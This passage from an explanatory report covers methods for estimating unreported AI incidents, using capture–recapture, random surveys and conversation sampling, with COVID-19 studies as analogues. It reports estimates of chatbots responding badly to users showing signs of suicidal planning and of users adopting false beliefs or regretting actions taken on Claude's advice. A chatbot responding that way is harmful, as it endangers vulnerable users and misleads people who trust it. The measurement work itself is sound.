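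A similar comparison could work for AI incidents that cause insured losses, such as a voice-cloning fraud against a company. It would not work for the faulty hiring software, because a rejected applicant has no policy to claim on. The results could also become outdated quickly, because reporting duties for AI are still new and changing. The cyber researchers expected their correction factors to change slowly, because the reporting of cyber incidents depends mainly on state laws.

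### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Capture–recapture estimates a total when no complete list exists. Ecologists use it to count animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish they catch have marks, the first catch probably contained a fifth of the fish in the lake, so the lake has about 500.

The same reasoning applies to two lists of incidents. If list A has n₁ incidents, list B has n₂ and m appear on both, then A contains a share m/n₂ of the incidents on B. Assuming A contains the same share of all incidents, the total is:

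**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

For 2025, for example, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of self-harm involving chatbots in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor. They do not say how many appear in both, so suppose for illustration that two do. The estimated total is then 6 × 3 / 2, or nine. The two lists together would contain seven different cases, so two more would be missing from both.

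With such small numbers, a single additional match greatly changes the result. The table also includes a standard correction for small samples, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result:

| Cases on both lists (invented) | Different cases found | Estimated total | With small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 13 |
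| 0 | 9 | No estimate | 27 |

The formula relies on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same kind of event in the same period.
- Researchers can tell when two entries describe the same event.
- Being on one list does not make an event more or less likely to be on the other.
- All events have the same chance of getting onto a given list. (It is enough if this holds for one of the two lists, provided the lists are independent.)

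The chatbot cases fit these assumptions badly. The six cases in the AI Incident Database include suicidal thoughts, while Mengesha and colleagues describe the OECD cases as suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm. Matching cases is also difficult because a death and a later lawsuit about it can appear as separate entries. If researchers don't recognise that both entries describe one case, they can undercount the overlap and overestimate the total.

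The most serious problem is that both collections depend on the news. Mengesha and colleagues think the two collections' sources probably overlap substantially. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and journalists cover 100 of them. Each database independently picks up 60 of those 100, and 36 appear in both. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 36, or 100, which is the number of incidents in the news and leaves out the 900 that journalists didn't cover.

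The same result holds for any level of news coverage. If journalists cover a share c of N incidents and the databases pick up shares a and b of those, the lists contain Nca and Ncb incidents and have Ncab in common. The formula gives:

(Nca × Ncb) / Ncab = Nc

The shares a and b cancel out, but c remains, so comparing even two excellent databases can't show how many incidents journalists missed. The estimate is usually lower than even the number of incidents that made the news, because both databases are more likely to include a story that appeared in 50 newspapers than one that appeared in one local paper. In the chatbot example, nine would at best be the number of cases that made the news, whereas Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million conversations.

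Lists from unrelated sources would work better. For voice-cloning fraud, researchers might compare complaints to banks with customers' survey answers, provided both recorded enough detail to match individual cases. A third list would let them test whether two lists overlap more than they would if they were independent. But no list based on victims' reports will include a fraud that the victim never noticed.

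### Capture–recapture in an epidemic

Epidemiologists have adapted capture–recapture to estimate undetected infections. Sarría-Santamera, Abdukadyrov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Accurate Estimation of COVID-19 Cases in Kazakhstan*, used a version that needs only daily cases and deaths instead of two lists of patients. It gives a lower limit on the number of hidden infections H:

H = sum over all days of [new cases × (new cases − 1)] / [1 + yesterday's new cases − today's deaths]

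If deaths exceed the previous day's cases, the formula sets the difference to zero. Kazakhstan had reported 359,887 cases by 1 May 2021, and this method estimated the total at 729,996.

That result depends much more on the formula than on what happened in Kazakhstan. If a country has 1,000 new cases and 10 deaths every day, the formula adds about 1,008 hidden infections a day (1,000 × 999 / 991). The estimated total is about twice the reported number, whether clinics find 5 percent of infections or 95 percent. Sarría-Santamera and colleagues list estimates for seven dates in Kazakhstan, all between 2.0 and 2.3 times the reported cases.

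They also estimated total infections from deaths, assuming that 0.5 percent of infections were fatal. The estimates were 4.0 times the reported cases in July 2020 and 1.9 times in May 2021, which suggests that detection had improved. The May 2021 estimate was 674,266 infections, which is below the supposed lower limit of 729,996.

The formula would be just as uninformative for AI incidents. If a database gained 50 incidents every day and there were no deaths to subtract, the formula would add 50 × 49 / 51, or about 48 hidden incidents a day. The estimated total would again be about double the reported number, even if the database had missed 99 percent of incidents.

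## Random samples of people and of AI conversations

All the methods so far start from recorded infections or incidents. A random survey estimates infections in the whole population, and dividing the official number of cases by that estimate gives the reported share p. This requires no epidemic model or other assumption about how a disease spreads.

### Indiana's survey in April 2020

Menachemi, Yiannoutsos and colleagues (2020), in *Population Point Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Based on a Statewide Random Sample*, describe a survey of this kind in Indiana. They drew names from tax returns, which list dependents as well as taxpayers, and contacted 15,495 people aged 12 and over. Between 25 and 29 April 2020, 3,658 of them came to a test site for a swab and a blood sample. After weighting the results to match the state's population, the team estimated that 2.79 percent of residents had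 a current or past infection, with a 95 percent interval from 2.02 to 3.70 percent. That gives:

**p = 17,792 confirmed cases / 187,802 estimated infections = 9.5%**

The interval for the infection rate implies that p is between about 7 and 13 percent. Of people with a current infection, 44 percent reported no symptoms in the previous two weeks, so they had little reason to seek a test.

A few days later, the team tested 898 volunteers from minority communities in Indianapolis, and 28.6 percent had a current or past infection. Applied to the whole state, that rate would mean 1.9 million infections, of which less than 1 percent had been reported. Infection was more common in these communities, but that probably explains only part of the difference from the random sample. Among Hispanic participants, the rate was 44.7 percent for the volunteers and 8.3 percent in the random sample, which included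 only 80 Hispanic people. Some volunteers probably came because they suspected they were infected.

The random survey may have had a milder form of the same problem, because only 23.6 percent of the people contacted took part. If infected people were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, the true infection rate was about 1.4 percent and p was about 19 percent. The antibody test also gives a false positive for about 0.4 percent of uninfected people, or 14 of the roughly 3,500 who took it. The survey counted only 38 people as having a past infection, so more than a third of those results could be wrong.

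### From two states to the whole country

Irons and Raftery (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*, used Indiana's survey and a smaller one in Ohio to estimate infections in every US state:

1. The surveys show how many people in Indiana and Ohio had caught the virus by a certain date. Comparing these numbers with deaths gives the share of infections that are fatal, 0.84 percent in Indiana and 0.83 percent in Ohio.
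2. With this fatality rate, each day's deaths indicate how many people caught the virus about three weeks earlier. This extends the estimate from the survey dates to the whole year.
3. Dividing confirmed cases by estimated infections gives the reported share over time. In both states it grew roughly with the square root of the number of tests per resident, and at a similar rate.
4. The other states had no survey in the model, but they published cases, tests and deaths. The relationship from Indiana and Ohio gives an estimate of their reported share, which the model combines with their deaths.

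Suppose a state has run 4 tests per 100 residents and detected 8 percent of infections. By the square-root rule, it will have detected 16 percent after 16 tests per 100 residents and 40 percent after 100.

Irons and Raftery estimated that 19.7 percent of Americans, or about 65 million people, had caught the virus by 7 March 2021. Tests had confirmed 1 infection in 2.3, so nearly 60 percent had gone unreported. Their model contains SIR equations, but its transmission rate can change every day, so the estimated level of infection depends mainly on the survey and death data.

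The estimate is less certain than one based on a survey in every state would have been. For Indiana on 1 May 2020, the model gives 14.7 infections per confirmed case, compared with 10.6 from the survey alone, probably because it has to fit a year of deaths with a single fatality rate. Connecticut ran its own random survey in summer 2020, which found antibodies in 4.0 percent of people, while the model estimated that 8.9 percent had been infected. Irons and Raftery left that survey out because only 7.8 percent of the people contacted had responded. This was reasonable, but it means that a random survey in a third state did not confirm the model. The CDC, which multiplied confirmed cases by factors for care-seeking and testing, estimated 83 million US infections by the end of 2020, while Irons and Raftery estimated 50 million.

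Barber, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2*, extended this approach to 190 countries and territories. They used 2,817 survey results to model what share of infections was reported in places without a survey. They corrected the surveys because vaccination also produces antibodies and some tests miss old infections.

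The AI equivalent would be to audit two companies thoroughly and find a published quantity, such as complaints per user, that predicts the share of incidents reported at the others. AI lacks a counterpart to deaths, meaning an outcome that every company records in much the same way and that follows a known share of incidents.

### Sampling a company's conversations

A company that stores its users' conversations has a nearly complete list of them to sample from. It can examine conversations that nobody complained about, and so find harm that the user never noticed. OpenAI has used AI models to look for failures across millions of conversations, and some of the failures the models found appeared imperceptible to users.

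The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote guides to the signs of three kinds of distress, reviewed them with mental health experts, and estimated how common the signs were in ordinary use:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
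| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(The first row covers only explicit signs for users, but also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts for messages.)

ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people a week. The number over a year could be from 1.2 million, if the same people show these signs every week, to 62 million, if they are different people each week.

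OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might change substantially. It did not say how many conversations it had examined or how often its detection system made mistakes. The figures also describe users' distress, not harm from ChatGPT. If someone mentions a suicide plan and ChatGPT responds well, no AI incident has occurred.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, did not include a new estimate of this share. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then, so if the share was still 0.15 percent, it represented at least 1.35 million people a week. Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that in October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT.

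In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, came closer to measuring harm. They analysed a random sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. The researchers looked for signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, or had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. For example, a user might send a message that Claude had drafted and later write that "it wasn't me".

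Sharma and colleagues found false beliefs of this kind in 0.048 percent of conversations (interval 0.045 to 0.052 percent) and regretted actions in 0.018 percent (0.016 to 0.021 percent). They think these rates are likely lower bounds, because many users who regret following advice never return to the conversation to say so.

The intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they account only for sampling error. The first model discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and one level can separate a moderate case from a severe one. If the whole process wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent.

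### From distress to harmful responses

Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate of bad chatbot responses in the United States on OpenAI's 0.15 percent. They took the 18 percent of ChatGPT's users who were American and scaled the result up to include other chatbots using shares of web traffic. The first and last months of the calculation look like this:

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
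| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) | 51,000 a week | 365,000 a week |
| Share of bad responses | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations with a bad response | 31,000 a week | 29,000 a week |

The calculation counts one relevant conversation per user per week. The monthly figures add up to 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues assume that the share of bad responses stayed at 60 percent until July 2025, fell to 20 percent in August and September, and was 8 percent after that. Monthly bad responses therefore rose with the number of users until mid-2025 and were back near their January 2024 level by December.

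The totals are probably too high, because the shares of bad responses come from OpenAI's tests on conversations chosen to be difficult. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News made a similar mistake when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9 percent of the time, a figure that apparently comes from a test in which 91 percent of responses met all of OpenAI's standards. If chatbots responded badly a quarter as often in ordinary conversations, the totals would be 0.6 million and 1 million. A response can also fall short of OpenAI's standards without harming anyone, and the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

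Other assumptions could make the totals too low. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to count everyone who sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the 0.15 percent covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. They also apply this October 2025 figure to every month since January 2024 and to every company's chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers.

The trend is more reliable than the totals, because an error that is the same in both years cancels when one is divided by the other. OpenAI estimated that its October update reduced bad responses in ordinary use by 65 percent, close to the 60 percent reduction (from 20 to 8 percent) that Mengesha and colleagues assume. The earlier part of the trend has weaker support. Their figures imply that bad responses fell by 87 percent between the older model GPT-4o and the October update, while OpenAI's clinicians found a 52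 percent reduction on a different set of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues allow for errors of this size, and give a 59 percent probability that chatbots became safer per conversation while use grew and a 10 percent probability that they became more dangerous. In the remaining 32 percent, the data do not support a classification.

### Why six cases out of four million is not a reported share

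The AI Incident Database has six individual cases of chatbots and self-harm for 2025. These six are people who came to harm or were in crisis, while the 4 million are conversations in which a chatbot responded badly. Most bad responses probably lead to no event that a journalist could report, so the ratio of the two counts, 1.5 per million, is not the reported share.

To calculate p, researchers would need to know what fraction of bad responses contributed to a suicide or similar crisis. If 1 in 100,000 did, there would have been 40 such cases in 2025, and the database would have recorded 15 percent of them. If 1 in 1,000 did, there would have been 4,000 cases, and the database would have recorded 0.15 percent of them. Researchers cannot get this fraction from a sample of conversations, because the log usually ends before the outcome.

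The survey in Indiana avoided the problem because confirmed cases and the infections it found were the same kind of event. A company could do the same by sampling for events that would also qualify for a database. For example, it could estimate how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that the user then reports following, and count how many of those cases became public.

### Sample size and false alarms

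Serious harm from a chatbot is rare per conversation, so a sample has to be large. To estimate a rate r within a relative error e, with 95 percent confidence, the required sample size is:

**n = 1.96² × (1 − r) / (e² × r)**

For an error of ±20 percent, this means finding about 96 real cases, however rare they are:

| Rate | Required sample for an error of ±20% |
|---|---|
| 2.79%, as for infections in Indiana | 3,300 |
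| 0.15% | 64,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in a million | 96 million |

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. If many come from the same few users, the sample has to be larger.

People cannot read a million conversations, so a classifier has to label most of them. When the harm is rare, many of the conversations that even a good classifier flags are harmless. Suppose 15 of 10,000 conversations contain signs of suicidal planning, a prevalence of 0.15 percent. A classifier that finds all 15 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others also flags about 100 harmless conversations. Only 13 percent of the flagged conversations are real cases, and counting all of them would give a rate of 1.15 percent, nearly eight times the true rate.

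The correction that Wu and colleagues used for Covid tests also works here, but it requires knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. If 115 of 10,000 conversations are flagged, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent implies 15 real cases. A rate of 0.9 percent would imply 25, and a rate of 1.1 percent only 5.

A better method is to have trained people read the 115 flagged conversations, which removes most false alarms. They would also have to read a random sample of the others to estimate how many cases the classifier missed. That is much harder, because five missed cases would be spread among almost 9,900 conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged such misses, saying that its filters sometimes fail to block content because a classifier underestimates how serious it is. It has also noted that signs of risk can be subtle or spread across messages.

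Reading a sample takes far less work than reading every suspicious conversation. A tiny group at OpenAI cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. A random sample could provide an estimate of how many disturbing conversations there are, though it would not help the people in the conversations it leaves out.

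### Asking people about harm

Surveys of people can cover harm that never appears in a company's logs, such as a fraud in which the victim only hears a cloned voice. Suppose researchers ask 20,000 randomly chosen adults whether they lost money to such a fraud in the past year. If 100 say yes and 5 of them reported it to the police, then an estimated 5 percent of victims report the fraud to the police, with an interval from about 2 to 11 percent.

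This method also produces false positives. If 0.5 percent of the other 19,900 people wrongly say yes, the survey counts about 100 people who weren't victims. Many people also can't tell whether a voice was cloned. And a survey misses people who died and applicants who never learned that faulty software rejected them.

Several surveys that Mengesha and colleagues cite measure exposure instead of harm. In October 2025, for example, 35 percent of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In spring 2025, 12 percent of US teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional support.

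For fraud, Mengesha and colleagues use surveys of victims to estimate unreported harm. The surveys, from 2005 to 2017, suggest that 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. In 2025 the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Multiplying these complaints by about 20 to account for unreported cases gives an estimate of 1.24 million victims.

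The multiplier is old and comes from a broader range of frauds. People who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than people who lose $50, which would make the estimate too high. The larger uncertainty is how many of these frauds involved AI. Only about 4,400 of the FBI's 73,000 investment fraud complaints that year mentioned AI. Applying the multiplier to those complaints gives 88,000 victims, a fourteenth of the other estimate. Even an accurate multiplier would leave this gap, because the survey did not ask about AI.

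### Harm that a sample misses

Random samples are of little use for studying very rare disasters. If 1.5 million conversations contain no case of a certain harm, the true rate is probably below 2 per million, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could still cause up to 200 cases daily. For a disaster that might happen once in ten years, researchers would have to rely on tests, near misses and investigations of individual events.

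Company logs also leave out what people do with AI models that run on their own computers. A criminal who runs a freely available voice-cloning model at home leaves no conversation for a company to sample. Sharma and colleagues also excluded users with malicious intent from the conversations they did have access to, so their rates don't cover deliberate misuse.

Where logs exist, the company controls them. OpenAI decided which signs to count and when to publish, and it warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. It is also defending lawsuits over mental health harm, which a California court has combined into one proceeding. A high estimate could help the plaintiffs. The figures would be more credible if an independent auditor drew the sample and applied the same definitions to every company.

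Privacy limits what an auditor could do. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that summarises groups of conversations so that researchers need not read them, and they could analyse only single conversations. Following the same users for months would reveal harm that develops slowly but would be far more intrusive. An auditor could instead ask users for permission to read their conversations, but, as in Indiana, the people who agreed might differ from those who refused.
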